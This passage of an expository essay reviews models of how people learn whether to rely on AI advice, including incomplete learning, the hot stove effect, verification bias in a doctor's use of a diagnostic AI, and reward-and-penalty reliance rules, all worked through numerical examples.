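If she cared only about her average accuracy over an endless series of cases, she could avoid the mistake by retrying a rejected AI on the 10th, 100th and 1,000th case, and so on. These trials would become so rare that their effect on her average would shrink to zero, but she would still keep gathering evidence. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, show that something similar is possible when later results are discounted. She can learn everything the data can reveal and still come as close as she likes to the best possible result. Other plans that perform nearly as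 well can end very differently. Insisting on learning the truth may therefore worsen her results very little, but if she only wants to do well, she has no strong reason to insist on it.

A doctor may also have a moral reason to be short-sighted, because trying out the AI puts the present patient at risk for the benefit of later patients. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* similarly assumes a supervisor who concentrates on the task at hand because the stakes are high.

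### Incomplete learning in economics

Economists studied this problem decades before anyone applied it to AI advice. Their usual example was a seller who doesn't know how demand responds to price and learns only from the sales made at the prices she tries. If she never learns how demand really responds, however long she keeps selling, they call it incomplete learning.

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, first showed that a seller may never learn what demand is like, even if she sets prices optimally. According to the summary by Harrison and colleagues, the seller chooses from a finite set of prices, discounts future profits and follows the best possible policy over an infinite future. It can be right for her to stop experimenting while she is still uncertain about demand, because at some point the expected value of another experiment no longer covers its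 cost.

McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, let the seller charge any price within a range instead of choosing from a limited menu. He kept discounting, which is essential to the argument, and assumed that one of two straight-line demand curves was true. Harrison and colleagues report that he could choose the two curves so that, even with the best policy, the seller had a positive probability of never finding out which one was true. This shows that such cases exist but not that they are common.

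Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, treated a much broader class of problems in which a person discounts the future and learns from the results of her own actions. They proved that under general conditions her beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the truth. Learning everything is best in only some problems. Aghion, Bolton, Harris and Jullien (1991) also extended Rothschild's finding to more general sets of actions.

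A stronger result applies to the doctor's problem. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, recall that if trying one option reveals nothing about the others, and the person discounts the future at all, there is always a positive probability that her best strategy will lead her to settle on the worse option. For a patient doctor, that probability may be tiny. All these results assume that people calculate perfectly. They show that intelligence and an unlimited number of decisions don't guarantee learning, but they don't show how often real users give up on a good AI.

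Harrison and colleagues work out how often a short-sighted seller gets stuck. In their example, a customer buys at price p with probability either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both formulas give 50%, so the seller learns nothing about which is true from whether the customer buys. If she thinks the second formula has a two-thirds chance of being true, 1 is also the price that maximises her expected revenue. As her belief approaches two-thirds, her price approaches 1 and she learns less from each customer, so her belief can converge on two-thirds without ever reaching it.

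If she starts out undecided between the formulas, their results imply that this always happens when the second is true and half the time when the first is, so she fails to learn three times out of four. The doctor with the AI gets stuck more abruptly, because she switches to her own judgement all at once, but in both cases the action that looks best produces no evidence.

A small amount of deliberate experimentation solves the seller's problem. In simulations with 2,000 customers, Harrison and colleagues had the seller charge a different price whenever her belief came close to two-thirds. With the best settings, she earned less in total than a seller who knew the true formula, by about the profit from four customers. When the different price was 1, which is uninformative, she lost the profit from 113 to 144 customers. The doctor can likewise give the AI an occasional case after she has lost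 confidence in it.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Their argument applies to any process that repeats what has worked and avoids what hasn't, including learning by individuals and competition between organisations, even if no one calculates optimally. They show that such processes are biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, particularly risky and novel ones. A risky option is more likely to produce a bad early run, and a novel one has no earlier record to offset a bad start.

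Denrell and March offer this as an alternative to explanations based on character or culture, such as a dislike of risk or change. Likewise, a doctor's refusal to use an AI program doesn't by itself show whether she distrusts machines or has reacted sensibly to a few cases that happened to go badly.

They also find that the bias weakens when people adapt more slowly, adapt less precisely or remember less reliably. In the doctor's problem, slower adaptation is equivalent to starting with a firmer belief, such as Beta(80,20) instead of Beta(8,2). She still expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, but now as if she had seen 100 earlier cases, so each new case changes her belief less. She would need 15 failures in a row at the start to give up, and she would almost never abandon an AI that really was right 80% of the time. But if it were right only 60% of the time, she would use it for about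 103 cases before dropping it, instead of 13. Denrell and March also note that slow learners are more likely to persist with options that are poor in the long run. Their general argument also covers simple rules that adjust reliance after each outcome without using Bayes' rule.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the bias also appears when people use an option less, without abandoning it, because they think it inferior. A doctor who still hands one case in 20 to the AI will eventually correct a mistaken low opinion of it, but she needs 640 cases to see 32 outcomes. If she changes jobs or the hospital replaces the AI before then, she may never correct her opinion.

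Denrell also finds that most people who learn by Bayes' rule in this way underestimate the option. For example, suppose a large group of doctors like those in the earlier table all start with a Beta(8,2) belief, and the AI is right 80% of the time. The 26% who give up end with estimates between about 67% and 70%, while the estimates of the rest approach 80%. The group's average estimate falls to about 77%, even though every doctor started with the right estimate and reasoned correctly. A survey of the group would show unwarranted pessimism about the AI, and the pessimists would be the doctors with the least experience of it.

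### Keeping score without following the advice

People can find out how good an AI is without following its advice. They can note what it recommends, decide for themselves and later check who was right. If the doctor can do this, she sees every outcome, and zero reliance is no longer absorbing. A run of early failures may still lead her to stop relying on the AI, but she will start again after seeing later successes.

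The objection is correct wherever people see the AI's answer even in cases they decide alone, and learn the truth whatever they do. A shop manager who ignores a forecast of tomorrow's sales can compare it with the sales figures the next evening, provided that her stock didn't run out. The online workers in the experiment by Li and colleagues saw every recommendation and every correct answer, so they could score the AI even on tasks where they overruled it. A model in which people learn only from the advice they follow would not fit that experiment.

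Elsewhere, one of the two conditions fails. The doctor can't check the recommendations of a program that she has switched off or no longer opens. Even if she sees a recommendation, she may not see how it would have turned out. A driver who rejects a suggested route knows how long her own route took but not how long the other would have taken. Checking also takes time, and someone who has decided that the AI is useless may see little reason to bother. She then faces the trial problem again, except that learning about the AI now takes effort instead of risking a worse decision. Because the effort is a smaller loss than that risk, she should be willing to keep checking the advice for longer than she would keep following it.

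Organisations can sometimes measure an AI's accuracy for its users. A hospital can run the AI in the background while its doctors decide without it, or test it on old cases with known outcomes. Several hundred old cases could distinguish an AI that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time, without exposing any new patient to a trial. But an archive of biopsied lesions includes only patients whom doctors thought worth a biopsy, and the AI may be more or less accurate on other patients.

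The doctor's own records have the same gap, since she gets no pathology report on the patients she sends home without a biopsy. So, as in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, what she can learn depends on whether she takes a biopsy, not on whose advice she followed.

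## When the outcome is seen only after acting

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (*Management Science*, published online 2023) analyzes how a doctor's opinion of an AI changes over an endless series of patients when she learns the truth only about those she biopsies. She may never make up her mind about an AI that is better than she is, and she may become certain that a worse AI is better than she is.

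### The model

The hidden state is again whether the patient's lesion is malignant. The doctor knows only p, the share of all lesions that are malignant. She has two yes-or-no opinions to go on, her own and the AI's. Her errors are independent of the AI's among malignant lesions, and also among benign ones.

The AI belongs to one of two types, better or worse than she is, and its type never changes. She knows the error rates of both types but not which type she has. Her belief b is the probability she assigns to having the better type. The following rates use her 70% accuracy from the running example.

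| | Says yes if malignant | Says yes if benign |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 70% | 30% |
| Better AI | 90% | 10% |
| Worse AI | 60% | 30% |

She takes a biopsy if the probability of cancer is at least r, a threshold that depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy. After a biopsy, the pathologist tells her whether the AI was right, and she updates b by Bayes' rule. If the AI's answer was yes, the odds that she has the better AI rise by a factor of 1.5 (0.9/0.6) when the lesion is malignant and fall to a third when it is benign. If the answer was no, the odds fall to a quarter when the lesion is malignant and rise by a factor of 1.29 when it is benign.

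If the doctor doesn't take a biopsy, she leaves b unchanged. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias. In medical statistics, that term describes the distortion that arises when researchers estimate a test's accuracy mainly from patients whose diagnosis was later verified. In the model, it covers both the selective feedback in medicine and the doctor's response to it, which is to treat unchecked patients as if they had never come in. The abstract of the paper's first version, from 2022, mentioned only the limit on what she observes and did not call it a bias.

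### Whose word decides

When she and the AI agree, she does what both suggest. When they disagree, her decision depends on b. The paper assumes that she would always side with the AI if she were sure it was the better type, and with herself if she were sure it was the worse type. Her choice must therefore switch at some value of b between these extremes, and this value is different for each of the two kinds of disagreement.

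Suppose that r equals p, so that she takes a biopsy whenever the two opinions together are at least as likely for a malignant lesion as for a benign one. If she says yes and the AI says no, the ratio of these likelihoods is

(0.7/0.3) × (0.4 − 0.3b) / (0.7 + 0.2b).

It equals 1 when b is 0.26. Below that, her own yes is enough for a biopsy. If she says no and the AI says yes, the ratio is

(0.3/0.7) × (0.6 + 0.3b) / (0.3 − 0.2b),

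which equals 1 when b is 0.13. Above that, the AI's yes is enough.

She therefore does whatever the AI recommends when her belief is above 0.26, and follows her own judgement when it is below 0.13. Between those values, she chooses a biopsy if either she or the AI favours one, so she overrules the AI only when she favours a biopsy and it recommends against one.

A small change in the probability of cancer she requires before taking a biopsy can reverse the rule for the middle range. If 20% of lesions are malignant and she requires 23% instead of 20%, the middle range runs from about 0.10 to 0.28, and within it she takes a biopsy only if both favor one.

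### Two benchmarks

De Véricourt and Gurkan first look at what the doctor would learn if she stuck to one of these rules, and then let her switch between them.

Suppose she always follows her own judgement and uses each biopsy only to check the AI's advice. Her belief then converges on the truth, whether she has the better AI or the worse one. Because she chooses whom to biopsy by her own opinion, she checks both the AI's yeses and its noes, and the better AI says yes to 90% of the malignant lesions she biopsies. If 20% of all lesions are malignant, her log-odds of having the better AI rise by an average of 0.060 per patient if she has it and fall by 0.080 if she has the worse one. If she starts undecided and has the better AI, she would need about 50 patients to become 95% sure of it. This assumes that the AI's errors are independent of hers. If the lesions that make her suspicious are also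 the ones that the AI reads most easily, the biopsies will make it look more accurate than it is.

Now suppose that she never overrides the AI. She takes a biopsy only when it says yes, so she never checks a no. Let α be the AI's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate. A share pα of patients produces a correct yes, which raises the log-odds by log 1.5, or 0.405. A share (1 − p)f produces a false alarm, which lowers them by log 3, or 1.099. The drift per patient is therefore

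0.405pα − 1.099(1 − p)f,

and it is zero when

p = 1.099f / (0.405α + 1.099f).

For the better AI this critical frequency is 0.110/0.475, or 0.23, and for the worse one it is 0.330/0.573, or 0.58. An AI's reputation drifts down if malignant lesions are less frequent than its critical frequency, and up if they are more frequent. So whichever type the AI is, the doctor becomes certain that it is the worse one if fewer than 23% of lesions are malignant, and the better one if more than 58% are. She reliably learns its true type only if the share is between 23% and 58%.

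The reason is how often each type says yes. When 40% of lesions are malignant, both types say yes to 42% of patients, so she loses nothing by ignoring how often the AI says no. At 20%, the better AI says yes to 26% of patients and the worse one to 36%. Much of the better AI's advantage is that it says yes to fewer healthy patients, and she gives it no credit for that. She does count its false alarms, which make up 31% of its yeses because cancer is rarer. At 70%, the better AI says yes to 66% of patients and the worse one to 51%. The worse AI's main fault is then missing cancers, which she never finds out about.

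*Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a press release from the authors' business school, ESMT Berlin, suggests that consistently overriding the AI can reinforce biased learning. In the model, however, a doctor who consistently relies on her own judgement always learns which type of AI she has, although she makes more mistakes in the meantime than she would by following the better type. Following the AI distorts what she learns about it.

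### When she can overrule the AI

In the full model, her belief determines whose judgement she follows, which in turn determines which cases she checks. The table shows the drift in her log-odds per patient when she follows the AI (b above 0.26) and when she follows her own judgement (b below 0.13).

| Share malignant | Better AI, follows AI | Better AI, follows herself | Worse AI, follows AI | Worse AI, follows herself |
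|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.015 | +0.060 | −0.215 | −0.080 |
| 40% | +0.080 | +0.084 | −0.100 | −0.115 |
| 70% | +0.222 | +0.121 | +0.071 | −0.166 |

The drift in the middle range doesn't affect the kind of outcome she reaches, because chance always moves her belief out of that range eventually.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the AI is better and malignancy is more common than the better AI's critical frequency, her belief converges to certainty that the AI is better, and she ends up following every recommendation. This happens at both 40% and 70%.

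At or below the critical frequency, her belief never settles, and neither full nor zero reliance on the AI can last. When 20% of cases are malignant, she follows the AI while she thinks well of it, but false alarms gradually lower her confidence in it until she returns to her own judgement. She then takes biopsies on her own suspicion, often finds that the AI was right to advise against them, and regains confidence in it.

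The cycle can be very slow. A doctor who starts 90% sure the AI is better would need, on average, more than 200 patients to lose enough confidence to stop following it in every case. Anyone who looked at her first hundred decisions might well conclude that her reliance had settled at 100%.

We can also estimate her average reliance in this example. Her log-odds neither grow nor shrink without limit, so their rises and falls must balance in the long run. The drift in the middle range is +0.020. If she spends a share m of patients following the AI, e in the middle range and o following herself, then

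0.015m = 0.020e + 0.060o.

Since the shares add up to 1, m must be between 57% and 80%. In the middle range, she follows the AI in 32% of disagreements, so her average reliance rate is between 71% and 80%. She makes the right decision for 81% to 86% of patients, but she could reach 90% by always following the AI.

The paper presents this as a new explanation for why people and machines appear to complement each other. In the model, a doctor who regularly overrules a better AI adds nothing of value by doing so. She overrules it because she hasn't found out that it is better, though her hospital might suppose that she is adding knowledge of her own.

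If the AI is worse, the doctor recognises this for certain as long as malignancy is no more common than the worse AI's critical frequency, 0.58. Above that frequency, she still becomes certain, but she may end up certain that the AI is worse or certain that it is not, and both have a positive probability. When 70% of cases are malignant, her belief in the AI tends to rise while she follows it and fall while she follows her own judgement, so either choice tends to reinforce itself.

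A doctor who is right in 70% of cases and starts out undecided, with a belief of 0.5 that the AI is better than she is, follows it from the beginning because her belief is above the threshold of 0.26. By a standard bound for random walks, the probability that her belief ever falls to 0.26 is less than 49%. So more than half the time she becomes certain that the AI is better, although it is right in only 63% of cases. If she had started out sceptical enough, the probability of this mistake would have been close to zero.

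The better AI's critical frequency is always lower than the worse one's, so she is never at risk of both failures at the same frequency. She may hesitate endlessly over a good AI when the condition is rare, or become wrongly certain about a bad one when it is common.

However, the three frequencies can't all apply to the same decision. The paper also requires that each source be worth following on its own and that she follow her own judgment when she disagrees with an AI she knows to be worse. With the error rates above, her threshold r must be between about 18% and 25% when 20% of lesions are malignant, between 36% and 47% at 40%, and between 67% and 76% at 70%. Setting r equal to p satisfies this each time, but it changes how bad one error is relative to the other. At 20%, a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. At 70%, an unnecessary biopsy would have to be more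 than twice as bad as a missed cancer, which is hard to imagine. The failure with the worse AI fits other decisions better, such as whether to take apart an expensive engine that may have a minor fault.

### When neither is simply better

De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a case where the doctor should always combine the AI's advice with her own judgment but doesn't know how. The AI can be one of two types. An alarm-prone AI misses few cancers but raises many false alarms. A yes from it is weak evidence of cancer, while a no is strong evidence against it, so she should take a biopsy only if both she and the AI say yes. A reserved AI raises fewer false alarms but misses more cancers, so she should take a biopsy if either of them says yes.

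An alarm-prone AI is more likely to recommend a biopsy, both when one is needed and when it isn't. Once the doctor is confident enough that her AI is alarm-prone, she takes a biopsy only when she and the AI both favor one. She then sees pathology reports only after the AI has recommended a biopsy, so every report strengthens her belief. This range of beliefs is absorbing, meaning that she can't leave it.

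The doctor ends up with the right rule if the AI really is alarm-prone. If it is reserved, she is certain to end up with the wrong rule when the condition is rare enough, and she may still do so however common it is. With the wrong rule, she sends home patients whom only she or only the AI had correctly flagged.

### Mistrust

People may distrust an AI for reasons unrelated to its record. The paper models this in two ways, with quite different consequences.

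In one version, the doctor gives her own judgement extra influence over her decisions. She takes a weighted average of two probabilities of cancer, one based on her own opinion and one on the AI's. As long as the weight on her own opinion stays within a certain range, the theorems still hold, though the thresholds for b move. The theorems depend only on the drift when she is nearly certain of one type or the other. If 40% of lesions are malignant, the range is 0.49 to 0.61. With a weight above 0.72, she would never let the AI change her mind, even though she would become certain that it was better. She would then be in the benchmark where she relies on herself.

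In the other version, she counts each of the AI's errors μ times, where μ is at least 1. This changes the drift itself. At 40%, she still recognises the better AI if μ is below about 2.2. Between 2.2 and 2.4 she never makes up her mind, and above 2.4 she becomes certain that it is the worse type. At 20%, she never makes up her mind even without mistrust, but if μ is above 2.3 she becomes wrongly convinced that the AI is the worse type.

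At 70%, some mistrust helps. She always recognises the worse AI if μ is at least 1.7, and she still recognises the better one if μ is below about 2.6. Between these values she is always right, because the extra weight on false alarms makes up for the missed cancers she never sees. She couldn't choose such a value without knowing how common the condition is, and the same level of mistrust wouldn't help a doctor judge the AI on rare conditions and might make her judgement worse.

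### Where the oscillation comes from

A doctor who used all the information in front of her would eventually stop changing her mind. Suppose 20% of lesions are malignant and she is undecided, with b at 0.5. She follows the AI, so one of three things can happen with the next patient.

| Event | Probability | New b under the paper's rule | New b if she also learns from a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI says yes, lesion malignant | 15% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
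| AI says yes, lesion benign | 16% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AI says no, no biopsy | 69% | 0.50 | 0.536 |

Under the paper's rule, her expected belief after this patient is 0.475, so she can predict before the patient arrives that she will, on average, think less of the AI afterwards. This is inconsistent, because if she has good reason to expect her opinion to fall, she should lower it now.

The final column removes the inconsistency by treating a no as evidence. The better AI answers no for 74% of patients and the worse one for 64%, so a no slightly favors the better type even if nobody checks it. When the doctor takes this into account, her expected belief is exactly 0.5. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. A doctor who updates by Bayes' rule on everything she sees may therefore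 change her mind many times, but her belief must eventually settle.

Her belief could settle and still be wrong, as it could for the doctor who gave up a separate AI program after a few failures and saw nothing more of it. In this model, though, the doctor sees a recommendation for every patient, and de Véricourt and Gurkan prove in their online appendix that with full Bayesian updating she always learns the AI's true type. She also learns it if someone tells her the outcome for every patient, including those she sends home. So either failure requires both selective feedback and a doctor who ignores what she could learn from the unchecked cases.

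The appendix also covers people who give the evidence from unchecked cases only a fraction ε of its proper weight. Setting ε to 0 gives the original model, and setting it to 1 gives full Bayesian updating. Both failures still occur if ε is small enough. In the example, she stops hesitating over the better AI at 20% once ε exceeds about 0.14. At 70%, she is sure to recognise the worse AI once ε reaches about 0.36. The results therefore don't require complete neglect, but with these error rates she must disregard most of the evidence from unchecked cases.

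### The case for the updating rule

The paper's argument from high stakes explains why the doctor doesn't take unnecessary biopsies to test the AI, but not why she would ignore how often it advises against a biopsy, which she can notice without putting any patient at risk.

For that, *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* draws on research in psychology and economics on salience, vividness and selective attention, including Schwartzstein's *Selective Attention and Learning* (2014). A doctor is more likely to remember a pathology report that contradicts the AI than a patient who goes home without a biopsy. It also cites medical researchers on verification bias in their own field, including Petscavage, Richardson and Carr (2011), who in their article's title call it "an underrecognized source of error" in assessing medical imaging. If people who evaluate tests for a living can overlook the problem,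 a busy doctor probably can too.

ESMT Berlin's press release explains the doctor's rule in everyday terms, saying that when people don't observe whether a recommendation was correct, their trust doesn't change and they learn nothing. In the same release, de Véricourt says people may fail to learn how to use machines well when they judge the machines only by whether their predictions were correct.

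The defence is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. This doctor knows how common cancer is and the exact error rates of both types of AI, and combines them correctly to make each decision. The doctor could therefore easily work out that the better AI should recommend a biopsy for 26% of patients and the worse one for 36%. Real doctors usually don't have such figures. If an AI rarely recommends a biopsy, they can't easily tell whether it is good at ruling out cancer, bad at detecting it or looking at unusually healthy patients. Ignoring the lack of a recommendation may then be sensible, since it is weak evidence. But the theorems don't describe a doctor who is that uncertain about the error rates, because they assume the doctor knows exactly how much each verified success or failure should count.

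### Learning with a wrong model

Verification bias is one example of learning with a wrong model, which economists including Esponda and Pouzo (2016), Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), and Frick, Iijima and Ishii have studied. In this literature, the learner's usual mistake is to leave the truth out of the possibilities she considers. The doctor does consider the true type of AI, but she misinterprets the data by treating the absence of a pathology report as equally likely with either type.

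Whether a certainty is stable depends on how well it fits the data that the decision-maker herself generates, as with the actions that Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack studied. A certainty is stable if, when her belief is close to it and she acts on that belief, the results on average push her belief back towards it.

When the AI is better and 20% of lesions are malignant, neither certainty passes this test. If she is nearly sure that the AI is better, she follows it and sees more false alarms than she expected. If she is nearly sure that it is worse, she follows her own judgment and sees the AI do better than she expected. Her belief therefore keeps moving back and forth. When the AI is worse and 70% of lesions are malignant, both certainties pass, and which one she reaches depends on her starting belief and on luck. In the remaining cases, only the true certainty passes, and she reaches it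 from any starting belief.

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) finds the same kind of lock-in for a firm choosing between a high and a low price. The firm considers two models of demand, neither of which has to be correct, and each implies a different best price. If each price produces sales figures that confirm the model behind it, the firm settles on one price forever, possibly the wrong one. This happens even though the firm experiments through Thompson sampling, which means it picks a model at random, according to how probable it thinks each one is, and charges that model's best price. As the firm grows more certain of one model, it tries the other price less often. Occasional experiments were enough to rescue a seller who had the true model among the possibilities, but they may not be enough when the true model is missing.

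Endless oscillation also occurs in models with no verification bias. *Learning to Choose with Categories* (2024) studies people who group similar options together and learn a value for each group. It constructs an unchanging decision problem with three groups that has no stable outcome if people respond sharply enough to differences in value. Their valuations then keep cycling, and the same happens in slightly different problems. The doctor's hesitation is similarly robust, since it occurs at every frequency up to 23% in the example and doesn't require an exact combination of numbers.

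## Simple rules that adjust reliance after each outcome

A doctor may become more inclined to use an AI when a case goes well and less inclined when one goes badly, without putting a number on its accuracy. We can write this habit as a rule that changes her reliance a little after every case. For the same doctor and the same AI, one plausible rule leads to full or zero reliance and another keeps reliance around 60%, so the AI's accuracy alone doesn't determine where reliance settles.

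Suppose again that the doctor can consult a separate program. For each patient she either adopts its answer, with probability x, or decides alone. The program is right in 80% of cases and she is right in 70%. Assume she always learns afterwards whether the decision she made was right, so that feedback is not selective. She chooses whether to adopt the program's answer before she sees it, so x is also her reliance rate.

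### Rewarding successes only

Suppose she reacts to successes and ignores failures. If she used the AI and it was right, her reliance x rises by a fraction γ of its distance from 1. If she decided alone and was right, x falls by a fraction γ of its current value. The fraction γ is the step size. With a step size of 0.1 and x at 50%, a success moves x to 55% if she used the AI and to 45% if she decided alone. An error leaves it at 50%.

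She uses the AI successfully with probability 0.8x and decides alone successfully with probability 0.7(1 − x). The average change per case is therefore

0.8x × γ(1 − x) − 0.7(1 − x) × γx = γx(1 − x)(0.8 − 0.7).

The last factor is the accuracy gap. This drift is positive when x is between 0 and 1 and zero only at 0 and 1, so an intermediate level of reliance can't last. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a drift of the same form in a model where the user's skill also changes.

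Mathematical psychologists first used the rule to describe how animals and people learn, and engineers later adopted it for machines. According to *Learning Automata*, a survey of the engineering work (Narendra and Thathachar, 1974), researchers first reported that the rule always found the best action. By the time of the survey, they knew that it can fail to do so, but that the chance of failure can be made as small as one likes by making the steps small enough.

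### How chance locks in the worse option

The drift is small compared with the effect of luck in individual cases. At 50% reliance and a step size of 0.1, the drift raises x by a quarter of a percentage point per case, while each success moves x up or down by five points. A run of successes on her own can bring the doctor's reliance close to zero. She then hardly ever uses the AI, so it has few chances to succeed and raise x, and each further success of her own lowers x again.

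Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, worked out when this happens. Their example is a fund divided between two traders. Each day the owners check one trader, chosen with a probability equal to that trader's share, and enlarge the share if the day went well. They prove that, with a constant step size, the fund may end up entirely with the worse trader, and that the probability of this is at least

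(1 − x)^(1/(γ × accuracy of the worse option)).

The proof rests on the chance that the better option never gets another trial. For a doctor whose reliance has fallen to 5%, with a step size of 0.1, the bound on that chance is 0.95^14.3, or 48%. She is therefore about as likely as not never to open the program again, even though it is better than she is and she is free to use it.

When reliance starts at 50%, the approximate chance that it ends at zero depends heavily on the step size. The last column shows how long reliance would take to rise from 50% to 95% if it followed the average change exactly.

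| Step size | Chance of ending at zero reliance | Cases to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34% | 150 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 290 |
| 0.05 | 6% | 590 |
| 0.01 | under 0.001% | 2,900 |

Lamberton and colleagues prove in general that the chance of failure approaches zero as the step size does. But a doctor with the smallest step in the table would need thousands of cases to benefit. By comparison, the doctor who used Bayes' rule needed about 32 outcomes to distinguish an AI that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time.

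The same luck can lead doctors to rely fully on an AI that doesn't warrant it. If the program were right in only 60% of cases, about 18% of doctors who started at 50% reliance with a step size of 0.1 would still end up using it for every patient. If it were as accurate as the doctor, there would be no drift, but Lamberton and colleagues show that reliance would still end at 0 or 100%. A doctor's chance of ending at 100% would equal her starting reliance. So a researcher who found that some doctors always used the AI and others never did could not infer that they disagreed about its quality, or even that its quality had influenced them.

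### Punishing failures as well

Now suppose that errors count as much as successes. If the doctor uses the AI and it is wrong, x falls by a fraction γ of its current value, as it does when she decides alone and is right. If she decides alone and is wrong, x rises by a fraction γ of its distance from 1. Every case now moves x part of the way to 1 or to 0.

It moves up with probability 0.8x + 0.3(1 − x), which covers the AI's successes and her own errors. The average change is γ times the difference between this probability and x:

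γ[0.8x + 0.3(1 − x) − x] = γ[0.3(1 − x) − 0.2x].

Setting this to zero gives

x = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%,

or, in general, the person's error rate divided by the sum of both error rates. At 60% reliance, the AI handles 60 of every 100 cases and makes 12 errors, and she handles 40 and also makes 12. The rule balances the number of errors from each source. It doesn't compare how often each source is wrong when she uses it.

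This resting point is stable, because below 60% her own errors push reliance up, and above it the AI's errors push it down. But it isn't the best level for her. She makes the right decision in 76% of cases there, and would reach 80% by always using the AI. If the AI were right in only 60% of cases, the rule would take her to 0.3/0.7, or 43% reliance, when zero would be best. The resting point also depends only on the ratio of the two error rates, not their size, so a doctor who is wrong 3% of the time and an AI that is wrong 2% of the time also produce 60%.

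A doctor who sees the advice for every patient, and adjusts x only after disagreements, would reach nearly the same level of reliance. If the AI was right in a disagreement, she raises x whether or not she followed it, because its success and her own error are both evidence for relying on it. Her reliance rate therefore comes to match the AI's 63% success rate in their disagreements, and her accuracy is again only about 76%. So an intermediate reliance rate does not prove good judgement, even though the doctor who could tell easy tasks from hard ones also had one.

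Lamberton and Pagès, in *A penalized bandit algorithm*, prove that if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, reliance under this rule converges to the resting point from any start. (Their printed formula for equal rewards and penalties has the better option's error rate in the numerator, but their equation for the average change gives the version above.) With constant steps, x keeps fluctuating, but the effect of its starting value on its average still fades. Thathachar and Oommen (1983), in *Learning Automata Possessing Ergodicity of the Mean*, call this property ergodicity of the mean. In the example, the long-run variance of x is 0.24γ. With a step size of 0.1, a doctor's reliance has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points around 60%, so it could easily be 45% one month and 75% another with no change in the AI.

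Lamberton and Pagès also let the penalty be a fraction ρ of the reward. With the running example's accuracies, their formula gives a resting point of 65% when errors count half as much as successes, 84% when they count a tenth as much and 98% when they count a hundredth as much. With any penalty, the doctor's own errors keep moving her back towards the AI, so her reliance can't get stuck at zero. If the penalty shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate, but not too fast, reliance on the better option converges to 100% with certainty.

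So the doctor does best if she is lenient towards errors without ignoring them. Under these rules, a doctor who takes every error of the AI as seriously as every success gives up most of the advantage of having the better adviser, even though she looks more conscientious. This result depends on her having no other way to compare the two accuracies. If she kept a tally of both, she could take errors as seriously as she liked and still choose correctly.

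### Correcting the weight on a numerical estimate

For numerical estimates, the size and direction of the error carry more information than a bare success or failure. Suppose the doctor estimates the thickness of a lesion as h, the AI's figure is a, and she answers h + w(a − h), where w is her weight on the advice. She then learns the true thickness, t, and changes w by

η × (a − h) × (t − her final estimate),

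where η is again a step size. If the AI's figure was above hers and the truth turned out to be above her final estimate, she should have moved further, and w rises. If the truth was below her final estimate, she moved too far, and w falls. The correction is larger when the error was larger and when the two estimates were further apart.

To find the average change, write the final error as (t − h) − w(a − h) and multiply it by (a − h). The average of (a − h)(t − h) is her error variance minus the covariance, σ_H² − c. The average of (a − h)² is the variance of the difference between the estimates, σ_H² + σ_A² − 2c. The drift is therefore

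η[(σ_H² − c) − w(σ_H² + σ_A² − 2c)],

and it is zero exactly at the best weight, w*. The rule reaches the right place because its average correction is proportional to the slope of the expected squared error, so it stops pushing only where no small change would help.

If her error variance is 4, the AI's is 1 and their errors are independent, the drift is η(4 − 5w), or 5η(0.8 − w). If errors are also independent from case to case, each case multiplies the average weight's distance from 0.8 by 1 − 5η. A step size of η = 0.1 halves the distance every time. The distance shrinks only if the step size is below 0.4, which keeps 1 − 5η between −1 and 1. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the average weight approaches 0.8 from alternate sides, and above 0.4 the swings grow.

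That condition ensures only that the average weight settles. An individual doctor's weight also varies with the luck in each case, and large steps amplify that variation. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each case multiplies the average squared distance from 0.8 by 1 − 10η + 75η² and then adds 4η². The multiplier is below 1 only if η is below 2/15, or about 0.13. At a step size of 0.2, the average weight across a large group of doctors would be exactly 0.8 after a single case, but the spread of their individual weights would grow without limit.

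Even below 0.13, a step can be too large to be useful. With a step of 0.1, the weight eventually varies around the correct average with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the variance of the doctor's final error is 1.6, which is worse than the 1 she would get by copying the AI's figure. With a step of 0.01, the standard deviation falls to about 0.07 and the error variance to 0.82, close to the best possible 0.80.

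The rule can't get stuck at zero the way the reward-only rule can, as long as the doctor still looks at the AI's figure and someone measures the lesion.

### Constant steps, shrinking steps and an AI that changes

With constant steps, the last few cases always influence reliance as much as early cases once did, so luck never averages out. Reliance can converge if the steps shrink as cases accumulate, but neither too slowly nor too fast. The steps must add up to infinity, or the doctor could stop short of the right level. If the sum of their squares is finite, the accumulated effect of luck also settles down. Steps proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of cases so far, meet both conditions. Taking a plain average of all past results is equivalent to using steps of this kind.

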